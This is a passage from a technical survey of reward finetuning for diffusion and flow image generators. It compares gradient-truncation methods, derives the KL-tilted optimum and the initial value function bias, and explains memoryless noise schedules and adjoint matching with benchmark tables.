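This gradient omits how a change to an early step alters what the network does later. For the Gaussian ODE sampler from the previous section, at T = 3, the exact derivative of the finished sample with respect to θ is 0.95. Detaching the inputs gives 3, because the linear term still makes the adjoint state grow but the score no longer cancels that growth. If a straight-line flow model produces the same Gaussian, the exact derivative is 1 and the detached one is π/4, about 0.79, so the error depends on how we write the sampler. With a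 single parameter, only the size of the update is wrong, but with millions, the update's direction also changes because the steps are weighted differently relative to each other.

In practice, the benefit of a steadier gradient often outweighed the error. Backpropagating through the full chain failed to optimise the reward without detached inputs, and detaching them roughly halved the number of iterations AlignProp needed. The paper then compared the methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5, giving each two hours on four GPUs. DRTune trained 5 of the 50 steps. The rewards included HPSv2.1, whose scores are not comparable with those of the earlier HPSv2, and image symmetry. The symmetry error is the difference between an image and its mirror image, divided by the standard deviation of the pixels.

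| Method | HPSv2.1 | Symmetry error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| ReFL, m = 20 | 39.4 | 0.733 |
| DRaFT-LV | 39.0 | 0.765 |
| DRaFT-10 | 37.6 | 0.725 |
| AlignProp | 34.0 | 0.784 |
| DRTune | 40.6 | 0.055 |

The paper attributes the symmetry result to early steps, which determine an image's layout. That is plausible, but AlignProp's gradients also reach early steps some of the time, and it did worst, probably because its slow updates left it far from finished after two hours. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of reaching early steps from the effect of speed.

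DRTune also worked on a larger model, Stable Diffusion XL, where it trained 3 of 25 steps. In a study with 400 prompts, people preferred the finetuned model's images to the original's 69% of the time, and to those of the commercial model Midjourney 37% of the time.

### A few-step model as a shortcut

Guo, Cui and colleagues (2025) argue in *SHORTFT* that DRTune's gradient errors make training unstable, and they shorten the chain instead. They use Hyper-SD, a four-step model distilled from Stable Diffusion 1.5, which means it was trained to cover many of the original sampler's steps in one while following roughly the same paths. During training, the model being finetuned performs some of the steps and Hyper-SD jumps over the steps in between. The gradient passes through the whole shortened chain, including its Jacobians.

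The gradient is then nearly complete, but it is computed through a different sampler. Hyper-SD's jumps do not exactly reproduce the results of the original steps, especially in fine detail, so a model trained only on the shortened chain produced incoherent details when it ran the full one. Guo and colleagues therefore train in four stages. Each stage restores the original steps in one more segment, starting from the noisy end, and uses shortcuts only after that segment. They also give different parts of the chain their own low-rank adapters. After training, the model runs its usual 50 steps without shortcuts.

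With six hours on two GPUs for each method, the results were:

| Method | HPSv2 | PickScore | Symmetry error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 26.9 | 20.5 | 0.853 |
| DRaFT-LV | 33.1 | 23.4 | 0.418 |
| DRTune | 32.8 | 23.2 | 0.207 |
| ShortFT | 33.9 | 24.2 | 0.138 |

ShortFT's HPSv2 score fell to 33.5 without the separate adapters, so more than half of its lead over DRaFT-LV came from them and not from the shortcuts. DRaFT-LV, which differentiates only the last step, halved the symmetry error here, although last-step training had barely affected it in the DRTune paper. The two experiments combined symmetry with different preference scores and allowed different amounts of computation. Last-step training can evidently change an image's layout, but less efficiently than methods that train early steps directly.

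ShortFT requires a few-step model that follows the same paths as the original model. Finetuning the few-step model itself, Hyper-SD, would be simpler, but it gave an HPSv2 score of 32.9 after a long run, compared with 36.0 for finetuning the original model with ShortFT.

### Two long jumps

LeapAlign, the method of Liang and colleagues, needs no second model. It runs the ordinary sampler without storing gradients, picks two of the states it visited, X_i and a later one X_j, and connects them with two straight jumps:

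X̂_j = X_i + (t_j − t_i) v(X_i)

X̂_N = X_j + (1 − t_j) v(X_j)

Each jump follows a single velocity over a long interval, so it generally misses the state the sampler reached. LeapAlign corrects the value by computing X̂_N + sg(X_N − X̂_N), which equals the true sample X_N but keeps the derivative of X̂_N. It replaces X̂_j with X_j in the same way. The resulting gradient has two direct terms, weighted by the lengths of the jumps, and one nested term, scaled down by a factor α between 0 and 1.

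The reward is therefore computed on the real sample, but its gradient is combined with derivatives from a different point. In their study of reward backpropagation for flow models, Wang and colleagues tracked the distance between X_N and X̂_N during a LeapAlign run and saw the reward collapse when that distance became very large. They do not establish whether the large distance caused the collapse or the collapse caused the large distance.

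### FlowBP and the four design choices

FlowBP, the framework that Wang and colleagues propose, separates sampling from differentiation. It runs the sampler without gradients and stores every state and velocity. It then picks a few steps, called the active set, and evaluates the network again at their stored states with gradients. To rebuild the finished sample, it adds up the recomputed velocities for the active steps and the stored velocities for the rest. The recomputed velocities equal the stored ones they replace, so the sum gives X_N exactly and the mismatch in LeapAlign doesn't arise.

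A method in this framework has to settle four things:

- the reward's input, which is either the finished sample or a one-step prediction of it
- the active set A, the steps that receive a gradient
- the weights w_i that combine their velocities
- the bridge, an optional step j through which the gradient can pass to earlier steps, with a strength α from 0 to 1

The gradient, with time running from noise to sample, is

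∂X_N/∂θ ≈ Σ_{i∈A} w_i ∂_θv(X_i) + α w_j ∂ₓv(X_j) Σ_{i∈A, i<j} w_i ∂_θv(X_i)

Each term contains at most one Jacobian, so Jacobians cannot compound over dozens of steps, and memory depends on the size of A rather than the length of the rollout.

Wang and colleagues test three versions of FlowBP. FlowBP-Sparse has no bridge and uses the sampler's own step sizes as weights, so it is similar to DRTune but with the reward evaluated on the finished sample. FlowBP-Bridge adds the nested term. FlowBP-Lagrange uses two jumps, as LeapAlign does, but fits a polynomial through several velocities in each interval, so the jumps end closer to the true states.

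The following table sets out what each method keeps:

| Method | Reward applies to | Steps with a gradient | Jacobians between steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReFL | One-step prediction | One random late step | None |
| DRaFT-K | Finished sample | Last K | All |
| DRaFT-LV | Finished sample and denoised copies | Last one | None |
| AlignProp | Finished sample | Last K, with K random | All |
| DRTune | One-step prediction | K equally spaced | Fixed numbers a_k |
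| ShortFT | Sample from a shortened chain | Some in each segment | Those of the shortened chain |
| LeapAlign | Finished sample | Two | One, scaled by α |
| FlowBP-Sparse | Finished sample | K random, mostly late | None |
| FlowBP-Bridge | Finished sample | K random, mostly late | One at most, scaled by α |
| FlowBP-Lagrange | Finished sample | A few in each jump | One at most, scaled by α |

Wang and colleagues finetuned three flow models on HPSv2.1 for 250 or 300 updates, with 25 sampling steps during training. They also tested one of the models on GenEval, which checks whether an image contains the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions.

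| Method | SD3.5-M, HPSv2.1 | FLUX.1-dev, HPSv2.1 | FLUX.2-Klein-base, HPSv2.1 | FLUX.1-dev, GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 28.8 | 30.2 | 28.7 | 63.3 |
| ReFL | 38.7 | 39.3 | 42.7 | 65.9 |
| DRaFT-LV | 38.2 | 39.0 | 42.3 | 68.3 |
| DRTune | 38.7 | 39.2 | 41.2 | 66.8 |
| LeapAlign | 39.2 | 40.6 | 42.5 | 67.4 |
| FlowBP-Sparse | 39.4 | 40.8 | 43.8 | 68.2 |
| FlowBP-Bridge | 39.7 | 41.2 | 43.9 | 68.8 |
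| FlowBP-Lagrange | 40.0 | 41.3 | 43.2 | 69.9 |

On four other scorers not used in training, a FlowBP version came first in 11 of 12 comparisons. But the margins are small. Every method raised HPSv2.1 by at least 8 points, and the best and worst differ by less than 3. Wang and colleagues also chose FlowBP's settings separately for each model, while each older method had one setting for all three, so some of FlowBP's lead may come from that tuning. ReFL, the oldest method in the table, beat the three other earlier methods on FLUX.2-Klein-base.

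One of their tests replaced the one-step prediction in ReFL and DRTune with the rebuilt finished sample and changed nothing else. On FLUX.1-dev, all five scores improved for both methods, with HPSv2.1 rising by 0.6 points for ReFL and 0.8 for DRTune. DRTune's gain closed about half of its gap to FlowBP-Sparse.

The evidence for the nested term is weaker. FlowBP-Bridge beat FlowBP-Sparse on most scores for FLUX.1-dev, where a moderate α worked best, but did worse on three of the four independent scorers for FLUX.2-Klein-base. The chosen α was 0.1 on FLUX.1-dev and 1 on FLUX.2-Klein-base, so no single value yet appears to work across models.

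### How many steps to differentiate

The sharpest disagreement is between the two studies from 2023. Prabhudesai and colleagues also trained on HPSv2, and after 100 epochs their scores, on the same scale as before, were 29.1 for K = 1, 31.4 for K = 10 and 33.0 for random K. This reverses the ranking that Clark and colleagues found. But Prabhudesai and colleagues' K = 1 run gained less than 2 points over the base model, while Clark and colleagues' run gained almost 8 and finished above every AlignProp variant. The conflict therefore comes mostly from how well last-step training worked in each study. The learning rate, the length of training or the gradient clipping could explain the difference, but neither group tested which.

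The comparison also depends on whether methods are given equal numbers of updates or equal GPU hours. A longer backward pass makes each update slower, so it looks better when the number of updates is equal. With equal computation, *Deep Reward Supervisions for Tuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* found that DRTune did best when it trained about a tenth of the steps, for samplers of 20 to 50 steps. DRTune's K, the number of steps it trains, differs from DRaFT's K because DRTune spreads these steps over the whole chain and its gradient never multiplies their Jacobians together.

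The video results in *Diffusion-DRF* agree with the DRaFT results at small K. *Diffusion-DRF* finetunes Wan2.1, a video model with 1.3 billion parameters, using 25 sampling steps and ordinary truncation, although its printed gradient omits the Jacobians between the last K steps. The reward comes from a frozen vision-language model that answers questions about each video. As K rose from 1 to 4, the score on a video benchmark improved by less with each added step. Memory use grew steadily and, by the figures in the previous section, reached roughly 74 GB at K = 4, on GPUs with 80 GB. The paper calls the truncated gradient biased but effective. Because K went no higher than 4, it is unknown whether the score would eventually fall, as it did for Clark and colleagues somewhere beyond K = 10.

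What the reward measures should matter as well. Late steps can strongly affect colour, texture and style, which preference models reward, whereas a target such as symmetry depends on early steps. Generating the right number of objects in the right places should also depend on early steps, but DRaFT-LV scored higher on GenEval than DRTune, LeapAlign and FlowBP-Sparse, all of which send gradients to earlier steps.

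Even FlowBP, which needs the same resources to train any step, mostly trains late ones, because Wang and colleagues choose the steps at random with a strong preference for the end of the chain. Their FlowBP-Sparse setting for FLUX.1-dev trains 3 of 25 steps per update. About two thirds of the trained steps are among the last five, and fewer than 3% are among the first twelve.

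## Which distribution reward finetuning reaches

The methods in the previous section all estimate the gradient of the same average reward. The distribution that training reaches depends mainly on the objective and on how much noise the sampler adds during training.

### Maximising the reward alone

An objective that consists only of E[R(X)] does not include the base model. The base model's weights are only the starting point of the optimisation, so how much of the base distribution is preserved depends on the learning rate and on when training stops. If the base model produces a standard Gaussian and the reward is R(x) = ax with a > 0, every gradient step raises the mean of the samples, and the expected reward has no maximum at which the optimisation would stop.

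A very weak penalty also differs from no penalty. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning of Continuous-Time Diffusion Models as Entropy-Regularized Control*, point out that as β shrinks towards zero, the tilted distribution concentrates on the highest-reward sample that the base model can produce. At β = 0, the optimum is the highest-reward point anywhere, even if the base model can never produce it. A learned reward is usually accurate only near its training data, so such a point may score highly and still be a bad sample.

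### Deriving the tilted distribution

With a penalty on the finished samples, the objective for a distribution p is

J(p) = E[R(X)] − β KL(p‖p_base), with X drawn from p

Write the tilted distribution with its normalising constant:

p_tilt(x) = p_base(x) exp(R(x)/β)/C, where C = E_base[exp(R(X)/β)]

C has to be finite. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

R(x) = β[log p_tilt(x) − log p_base(x) + log C]

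When we substitute this into J, the terms in log p_base cancel and leave

J(p) = β log C − β KL(p‖p_tilt)

The first term does not depend on p, so maximising the penalised reward is the same as minimising the divergence. The divergence is zero only at p = p_tilt, so the tilted distribution is the only optimum. In the Gaussian example, multiplying the density by exp(ax/β) moves the mean to a/β and leaves the variance at 1.

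### Penalising whole paths

Computing this penalty directly requires the densities of finished samples under both models, which have no convenient formula. Beltran-Velez, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along*, consider the final densities of flow models too unreliable to optimise with.

The probability of a whole path is much simpler, because it is a product of Gaussian steps. Suppose the finetuned and base samplers start from the same noise distribution and add noise of the same size σ(t), but have drifts μ(t, x, θ) and μ(t, x, θ₀). From the same state x, a step of length h then draws from one of two Gaussians with the same variance, σ²h, whose means differ by h times the difference in drift. The KL divergence between two such Gaussians is the squared distance between their means divided by twice the variance:

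h ‖μ(t, x, θ) − μ(t, x, θ₀)‖²/(2σ(t)²)

The divergence between the paths is the sum of these terms, averaged over rollouts of the finetuned sampler. As h goes to zero, the sum becomes an integral:

path KL = E[∫₀ᵀ ‖μ(t, X_t, θ) − μ(t, X_t, θ₀)‖²/(2σ(t)²) dt]

Girsanov's theorem gives the same result directly in continuous time. It states how much more likely a path is under one SDE than under another with the same noise. Setting σ = √2 gives the factor of ¼ in the earlier formula for Marion and colleagues' sampler. The noise levels must match exactly because the path KL between SDEs with different noise levels is infinite.

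The path KL is never smaller than the divergence between the finished samples. It splits into two parts:

path KL = KL(p‖p_base) + the average divergence between the two samplers' paths to the same finished sample

So finetuning can be penalised for reaching the same distribution by a different route. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) criticises penalties on changes in velocity for the same reason. It keeps such a penalty for stability and adds a term that acts directly on the generated distribution.

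The extra part need not change the optimum, however. If we could choose any distribution over whole paths, the derivation above would apply unchanged, and the best choice would multiply the probability of each base-model path by exp(R/β)/C. Because this factor depends only on where the path ends, paths with the same endpoint would keep their relative probabilities. The second part of the penalty would then be zero, and the finished samples would follow the tilted distribution. But a standard sampler cannot reach this optimum, because its starting noise is fixed.

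### The initial value function bias

Some starting noises lead to good samples more often than others. Tilting the paths makes those starting noises more common, but an ordinary sampler always draws X₀ from the same standard Gaussian. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues call the resulting error the initial value function bias. It arises as follows, for a sampler that runs from t = 0 to t = 1:

1. The sampler draws X₀ = x₀. Training can change only what happens afterwards.
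2. The objective is therefore an average of separate problems, one for each x₀. Each weighs the reward against the path KL for rollouts that start at x₀.
3. Each problem has its own tilted optimum, p_base(x₁|x₀) exp(R(x₁)/β)/C(x₀), where C(x₀) is the average of exp(R/β) over base-model rollouts from x₀.
4. Averaging these optima over the fixed starting noise gives

p(x₁) = p_base(x₁) exp(R(x₁)/β) × E_base[1/C(X₀) | X₁ = x₁]

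The last factor should be the constant 1/C, but it generally varies with x₁. If good samples tend to come from starting noises with a large C(x₀), the factor is smallest for those samples and cancels part of the tilt. The bias is named after the value function at the start, β log C(x₀), which is the best penalised reward achievable from x₀.

### A Gaussian example

Suppose the base sampler produces

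X₁ = ρX₀ + √(1−ρ²) Z

where X₀ is the starting noise and Z stands for all the noise added later, both standard Gaussian. The correlation ρ measures how much the finished sample depends on where it started. The reward is aX₁ and β = 1, so the tilted distribution has mean a and variance 1.

For a fixed X₀ = x₀, the base model's samples have mean ρx₀ and variance 1 − ρ². Tilting a Gaussian by exp(ax) moves its mean by a times its variance, so the new mean is ρx₀ + a(1 − ρ²). The average of x₀ is zero, so the penalised optimum has mean a(1 − ρ²), and its variance is still 1. At ρ = 0.8, the mean shifts by 0.36a instead of the intended a.

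A deterministic sampler is the limiting case ρ = 1. Each starting noise leads to only one finished sample, and tilting a distribution concentrated on a single point leaves it unchanged, so the optimum is the base model itself. The path KL formula has σ in the denominator, so the KL penalty for any given change to the drift goes to infinity as σ goes to zero.

For a straight-line flow model of standard Gaussian data, sampled as an SDE with constant noise σ, ρ² works out as exp(−πσ²/2). The bias then depends on the noise level as follows:

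| Constant noise σ | Correlation ρ | Mean of the penalised optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.32a |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.79a |
| √2 | 0.21 | 0.96a |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.998a |

A smaller β would correct the error for this linear reward, but not for rewards in general. With the linear reward and ρ = 0.8, setting β = 0.36 restores the mean to a. Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026), in *Are we really tilting?*, give the corresponding formulas for a quadratic reward, −(x − a)². At β = 1 the correct tilt has mean 0.67a and variance 0.33, but with ρ = 0.8 the penalised optimum has mean 0.42a and variance 0.43. Lowering β until the mean is right reduces the variance to 0.19. They prove that, in this Gaussian setting, no schedule that leaves the finished sample dependent on X₀ can produce the correct tilt.

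### Learning the starting noise

Uehara and colleagues remove the bias by training the distribution of X₀ as well. If the new starting distribution is ν and the old one is p₀, the full path KL also includes KL(ν‖p₀). Tang (2024), in *Fine-tuning of diffusion models via stochastic control*, shows that the problem then separates into two: find the best drift for every starting point, and then the best distribution of starting points. The second has the same form as the original tilting problem, with the value function as the reward, so its solution is

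ν(x₀) = p₀(x₀) C(x₀)/C

In the Gaussian example, this moves the mean of the starting noise to ρa. At ρ = 0.8 the shifted noise contributes 0.64a to the final mean, and the changed drift contributes the missing 0.36a. (The objective that Uehara and colleagues print gives the starting-noise term half its proper weight, which here would produce a mean of 1.64a. Tang has the correct weight, and so does their algorithm.)

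The tutorial by Uehara and colleagues states that a sum of per-step KL penalties leads exactly to the tilted distribution, which appears to contradict other work. The statement is true in their setting because the optimisation includes the distribution of the starting noise.

The algorithm, called ELEGANT, has three stages:

1. Run the base model from many starting noises and train a network to predict the value function from x₀.
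2. Train a second SDE sampler to produce starting noise from ν. It always begins at the same fixed point, so there is only one C(x₀) and this stage has no bias of its own.
3. Finetune the original model, starting its rollouts from the noise that the second sampler produces.

Uehara and colleagues use a whole sampler in stage 2 because ν can have several separate peaks, which a single Gaussian would miss.

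Stage 1 is difficult when β is small because the exact value function requires the average of exp(R/β), which a few very high rewards can dominate. Uehara and colleagues recommend predicting the average reward instead. This is correct up to a constant if the rewards are spread around their average in the same way for every starting noise x₀, but the error can be large when the spread differs. Suppose one starting noise always leads to a reward of 0, while another leads to 1 or −1 with equal probability. Their average rewards are equal, but at β = 0.1 the exact solution multiplies the second one's probability by about 11,000 relative to the first.

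In a test on fluorescent protein sequences, ELEGANT reached a reward of 0.98 with a path KL of 32, while a reinforcement learning method with a KL penalty reached 0.96 with a path KL of 95. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the learned starting noise, because the two methods also optimise the objective differently. Comparing ELEGANT with its version without learned starting noise doesn't isolate the effect either, because that version also had no KL penalty.

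Domingo-Enrich and colleagues object that learning ν merely moves the difficult tilting problem to the starting noise and requires an extra model. That model also has to run every time someone generates a sample.

For a deterministic model with very few steps, though, changing only the noise can be attractive. If the generator is a fixed map M, tilting the distribution of its input z by exp(R(M(z))/β) tilts the distribution of its output x by exactly exp(R(x)/β). *Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) trains a noise distribution towards this kind of target, with a KL penalty that keeps it near the original noise. The reward was ImageReward, a model of human preferences. It rose by 0.25 with a penalty weight of 0.01 and by 0.19 with no penalty, but the reported uncertainties of about 0.1 make the difference unclear. Stronger penalties kept the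 noise too close to its original distribution.

### The memoryless schedule

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues leave the starting noise alone and choose σ(t) so that the finished sample does not depend on it. C(x₀) is then the same for every x₀, and the unwanted factor in the optimum becomes the constant 1/C. They call a noise schedule with this property memoryless. For a straight-line flow model, the schedule is

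σ(t) = √(2(1−t)/t)

It is infinite at t = 0 and falls to zero at t = 1. Early on, the sampler mixes so strongly that its later states don't depend on where it started, and near the end it converges to a sample.

Dandapanthula and Boffi give a short proof by running the SDE backwards from a finished sample. For an arbitrary noise schedule, the backward drift contains the score, which depends on the data. With exactly this σ(t), the two score terms cancel and leave a backward drift of −X/t. The backward process is then plain noising, so given X₁, the state at time t is Gaussian with mean tX₁ and standard deviation 1 − t. At t = 0 the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, whatever X₁ was.

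For a general mixture m_t X₁ + n_t X₀ of data and noise, the formula is

σ(t)² = 2n_t(n_t m_t′/m_t − n_t′)

where the primes are time derivatives. For the diffusion model that Marion and colleagues use, it gives σ = √2, the noise level their SDE sampler already has. That sampler runs for a finite time T, which leaves a factor of e^{−T} between the starting noise and the finished sample. At T = 3 and with standard Gaussian data, the correlation is 0.05 and the bias is only a quarter of one percent. The bias is therefore mostly a problem for deterministic samplers and for flow models with too little added noise. In a one-dimensional test by Domingo-Enrich and colleagues, finetuning a flow model with constant noise gave visibly wrong distributions, and the memoryless schedule gave the correct one.

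In terms of the velocity network, the training SDE is

dX_t = [2v_θ(X_t, t) − X_t/t] dt + √(2(1−t)/t) dB_t

and the path KL becomes

E[∫₀¹ (t/(1−t)) ‖v_θ(X_t, t) − v_base(X_t, t)‖² dt]

The penalty for the same change in velocity is 81 times as large at t = 0.9 as at t = 0.1, because there is much less noise near the end that could account for the change. Adjoint matching, a regression method that Domingo-Enrich and colleagues introduce alongside the schedule, optimises the reward objective with this penalty.

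Dandapanthula and Boffi note that the infinite noise at t = 0 makes the sampler numerically unstable, and that practitioners instead use schedules that are not memoryless. Starting slightly late does little harm in itself. With standard Gaussian data, starting at t = 0.02 leaves a correlation of only 0.02. Step size matters more, since one Euler step of length 0.02 from there gives the state a variance of 1.96 instead of the correct 0.92.

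### Sampling after training

A developer who finetunes with the memoryless schedule can still use a fast deterministic sampler afterwards. At the optimum, paths with the same endpoint keep the relative probabilities they had under the base model. Under this schedule, the state at time t is therefore still the sum of tX₁ and Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 − t, but X₁ now comes from the tilted distribution. Flow matching trains on such sums, so the finetuned network is the velocity network that flow matching would have learned from tilted data. The usual conversion between velocity and score still holds, so we can set σ to zero, or to any other schedule, and get the same distribution of finished samples.

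Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that only the schedule above guarantees that the finetuned model reaches the tilted distribution with samplers other than its training SDE. Some noisier schedules are also memoryless, but models finetuned with them reach the tilted distribution only when sampled with the training SDE. A model finetuned with learned starting noise generally has to be sampled with both that noise distribution and its training SDE.

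Rejection sampling avoids the path KL. It draws samples from the base model, accepts each with probability proportional to exp(R/β), and retrains the model on the accepted ones. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025) shows that a generalised form of this procedure enforces a KL constraint on finished samples without computing their densities. Rejection sampling, like keeping the best of many samples, is inefficient when the base model rarely produces good ones.

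The memoryless schedule has become a common basis for comparing later algorithms, as in *A unified perspective on fine-tuning and sampling with diffusion and flow models* (2026). But the schedule's guarantee assumes a perfectly trained base model. If the base model is imperfect, the noisy sampler used for finetuning and the deterministic sampler used for generation have different output distributions even before finetuning. The penalty then keeps the model close to the noisy sampler's distribution, which may not be the one users liked.

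## Adjoint matching, which replaces backpropagation with regression

With the memoryless schedule, maximising the expected reward minus β times the path KL yields the tilted distribution. Backpropagating through every noisy sampling step optimises this objective directly, but the gradients are unstable. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues introduced adjoint matching together with the schedule. The method computes a target for the network at each state the sampler visited and fits the network to those targets by least squares.

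### Finetuning as a control problem

Stochastic optimal control is the theory of steering a noisy process towards a goal with as little effort as possible. Here the process is the base sampler, with drift b(x, t), and a control u(x, t) pushes it off its usual course:

dX_t = [b(X_t, t) + σ(t)u(X_t, t)] dt + σ(t) dB_t

The control changes the drift by σu, so the path KL is the average of ∫½‖u‖² dt, and the objective becomes

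maximise E[R(X_1) − (β/2) ∫₀¹ ‖u(X_t, t)‖² dt]

The value function J\*(x, t) is the highest expected reward, minus the penalty still to come, that a sampler at state x and time t can achieve. At t = 0 it is the β log C(x₀) of the previous section. Pushing with strength u for a short time h raises the expected outcome by h σu·∇J\* and adds hβ‖u‖²/2 to the penalty. The best compromise is

u\*(x, t) = (σ(t)/β) ∇ₓJ\*(x, t)

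(Control theorists usually minimise a cost, the negative of this objective, so in their papers the formula has a minus sign.)

We don't know J\* in advance, but we can estimate the corresponding function for the current control, J_u(x, t), which is the expected reward minus the remaining penalty if the sampler continues with u. Its gradient is the average of the adjoint state a_t over rollouts that pass through x at time t, provided a_t includes the effect of the penalty. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that only the optimal control satisfies u = (σ/β)∇J_u everywhere. This suggests running the sampler, computing adjoint states, moving u towards σa_t/β, and repeating.

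### The algorithm

For a straight-line flow model, each update does the following:

1. Run the current model v_θ from noise to finished sample with the memoryless schedule. Keep the states X_t, but don't record the operations for differentiation.
2. Compute the reward gradient at the finished sample and set ã_1 = ∇R(X_1).
3. Work backwards along the stored states with ã_{t−h} = ã_t + h(∇ₓb)ᵀã_t, where b(x, t) = 2v_base(x, t) − x/t is the drift of the base model.
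4. At each stored state, compare u = (2/σ)(v_θ − v_base) with σã_t/β and add up the squared differences.
5. Take a gradient step on this sum, treating X_t and ã_t as constants.

In terms of the velocity, step 4 fits v_θ(X_t, t) to the target

v_base(X_t, t) + ((1 − t)/(βt)) ã_t

so the network learns the base velocity plus a correction towards higher reward. (In the version for diffusion models that Domingo-Enrich and colleagues print, the adjoint starts from the reward gradient with the wrong sign for the loss. A program that followed it literally would lower the reward.)

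### The lean adjoint

Step 3 uses only the base model. The full adjoint equation also accounts for the way a change of state alters later controls and their penalty:

da_t/dt = −(∇b)ᵀa_t − (∇u)ᵀ(σa_t − βu)

Regression onto the full adjoint state is not a new algorithm. If we expand the square and differentiate with respect to θ, we get exactly the gradient that the ordinary adjoint method computes. The new idea is to drop the last term. At the optimum, βu equals the average of σa_t given X_t, so the term averages to zero there. What remains is the lean adjoint:

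dã_t/dt = −(∇b)ᵀã_t, with ã_1 = ∇R(X_1)

Away from the optimum, dropping the term means that the regression no longer follows the gradient of the objective. If it settles, though, it settles at the optimum. At that point βu equals the average of σã_t given X_t, because least squares fits the average. The dropped term, with ã_t in place of a_t, then averages to zero, so we can add it back without changing the average of the lean adjoint. That average now satisfies the same equation as the average of the full adjoint state, and the equation has only one solution. So u = (σ/β)∇J_u, and u is optimal.

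A sampler that starts at 0 and only adds noise, with b = 0 and σ = 1, gives a simple example of the iteration. Its output is a standard Gaussian. With R(x) = −x²/2 and β = 1, the tilted distribution has variance 1/2 and the optimal control is −x/(2 − t). Since b = 0, the lean adjoint is −X_1 at every time, so the regression fits the control to −X_1. If we start from u = 0 and refit the control completely after each large batch of rollouts, the successive fits have coefficients of 1, 0.37, 0.53 and 0.49 on −x near t = 0, approaching the correct 0.5. The first fit overshoots because its rollouts come from the uncontrolled sampler.

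### Memory, computation and variance

Adjoint matching stores the activations of only one network call at a time, because steps 3 and 4 treat each state separately. It therefore uses much less memory than plain backpropagation, but only a little less than checkpointing. It also needs the frozen base model at every training update.

Adjoint matching also takes more compute per rollout than full backpropagation with checkpointing. By the same count used for checkpointing, a 50-step rollout takes 50 forward passes to generate, about 100 for the backward equation, which differentiates only with respect to the state, and 150 for the regression. The total is about 300, compared with 200 for backpropagation. Regressing on a subset of the states would reduce the total.

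The stronger argument for adjoint matching is that the lean adjoint multiplies the Jacobians of the fixed base model, and each parameter gradient then passes through only one network call. Full backpropagation instead multiplies the Jacobians of the network being trained, and can push that network toward changes that make its Jacobians badly behaved. Adjoint matching's regression targets can still be very large if the base model has large Jacobians.

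Domingo-Enrich and colleagues suggest that dropping terms with zero average can also reduce the variance of the targets. Whether it does depends on the reward. In the example above, at the optimum and near t = 0, the lean target has variance 0.5 and the full adjoint state has variance 0.25. If we change the reward to +x²/4, the lean target still has variance 0.5, but the full adjoint state has variance 1.

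Both do far better than an earlier regression method, which weighted each path to imitate sampling from the optimal process. The variance of the weights grows exponentially with the dimension, which rules the method out for images.

### The text-to-image experiments

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues finetuned their own flow-matching model, which generates 512 by 512 pixel images from text. The reward was ImageReward multiplied by a constant λ, which corresponds to 1/β. They compared adjoint matching with ReFL, two versions of DRaFT, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from ranked pairs of images without using the reward's gradient. They also solved the same control problem in two ways by ordinary differentiation. The continuous adjoint method derives the backward equation and then discretises it, while the discrete adjoint method differentiates the solver's steps.

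Each method had roughly the same running time. The scores below are averages over three training runs, each with 40,000 training prompts and 1,000 test prompts, and are for images generated with the deterministic sampler. ClipScore measures agreement with the prompt, and PickScore and HPSv2 estimate human preference. None of the three was the training reward. Diversity is the average difference between images for the same prompt.

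| Method | ClipScore | PickScore | HPSv2 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 28.3 | 18.2 | 17.9 | 56.5 |
| DPO | 27.8 | 17.9 | 17.3 | 54.1 |
| ReFL | 30.1 | 19.1 | 23.1 | 32.7 |
| DRaFT-1 | 31.0 | 19.4 | 24.4 | 27.4 |
| DRaFT-40 | 30.1 | 19.5 | 24.1 | 36.5 |
| Discrete adjoint, λ = 12,500 | 29.3 | 18.8 | 19.7 | 53.4 |
| Continuous adjoint, λ = 12,500 | 29.5 | 19.0 | 21.3 | 48.4 |
| Adjoint matching, λ = 1,000 | 31.4 | 19.6 | 23.3 | 43.1 |
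| Adjoint matching, λ = 12,500 | 31.7 | 19.8 | 24.5 | 37.2 |

With the larger λ, adjoint matching tied with DRaFT-1 on HPSv2 (the difference of 0.1 is smaller than the standard errors) and kept noticeably more diversity. DRaFT-40 came close to adjoint matching on everything except ClipScore. The advantage over the best baselines is therefore real but narrower than the paper's claim that adjoint matching outperforms them on all metrics. Adjoint matching still lost a third of the base model's diversity at this setting. With λ = 1,000 it lost less diversity but scored about a point lower on HPSv2. DRaFT has no penalty, so the equivalent adjustment is to stop training earlier.

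Regression onto the full adjoint state has the same gradient as the continuous adjoint method, so dropping the extra term, as the lean adjoint does, is probably what raised HPSv2 from 21.3 to 24.5 in the same running time. The models fine-tuned with the two ordinary adjoint methods had higher diversity, a sign that they had not moved far from the base model.

These experiments also measured the effect of an imperfect base model. Before finetuning, switching from the deterministic sampler to the memoryless one, which adjoint matching uses for its training rollouts, lowered ClipScore from 28.3 to 24.2. After finetuning, the gap shrank to about one point, with 31.7 for the deterministic sampler and 30.6 for the memoryless one.

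### A derivation from the maximum principle

The lean adjoint began as a simplification. Its inventors justified it afterwards, but only for controls that are added to the drift and have a quadratic penalty. *Adjoint Matching through the Lens of the Stochastic Maximum Principle* (Domingo-Enrich and Han, 2026) derives it from classical control theory.

For a process without noise, Pontryagin's maximum principle says that the best control at each moment maximises the drift's effect on the outcome, as measured by the adjoint state, minus the running penalty. The method of successive approximations, an old algorithm based on this principle, simulates the process forwards, solves the adjoint equation backwards, chooses the best control at every moment, and repeats. Noise adds an unknown term to the adjoint equation that keeps the adjoint state from depending on future noise. Finding this term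 requires the matrix of second derivatives of the value function, which has one row and one column for each coordinate of the sample.

The lean adjoint avoids this matrix by letting each rollout's adjoint depend on future noise, which the regression then averages out. Domingo-Enrich and Han prove that small gradient steps on the lean loss, averaged over rollouts, follow a continuous version of the method of successive approximations. In the noiseless case, that method can diverge if an update changes the control too much, so they suggest limiting the size of each update.

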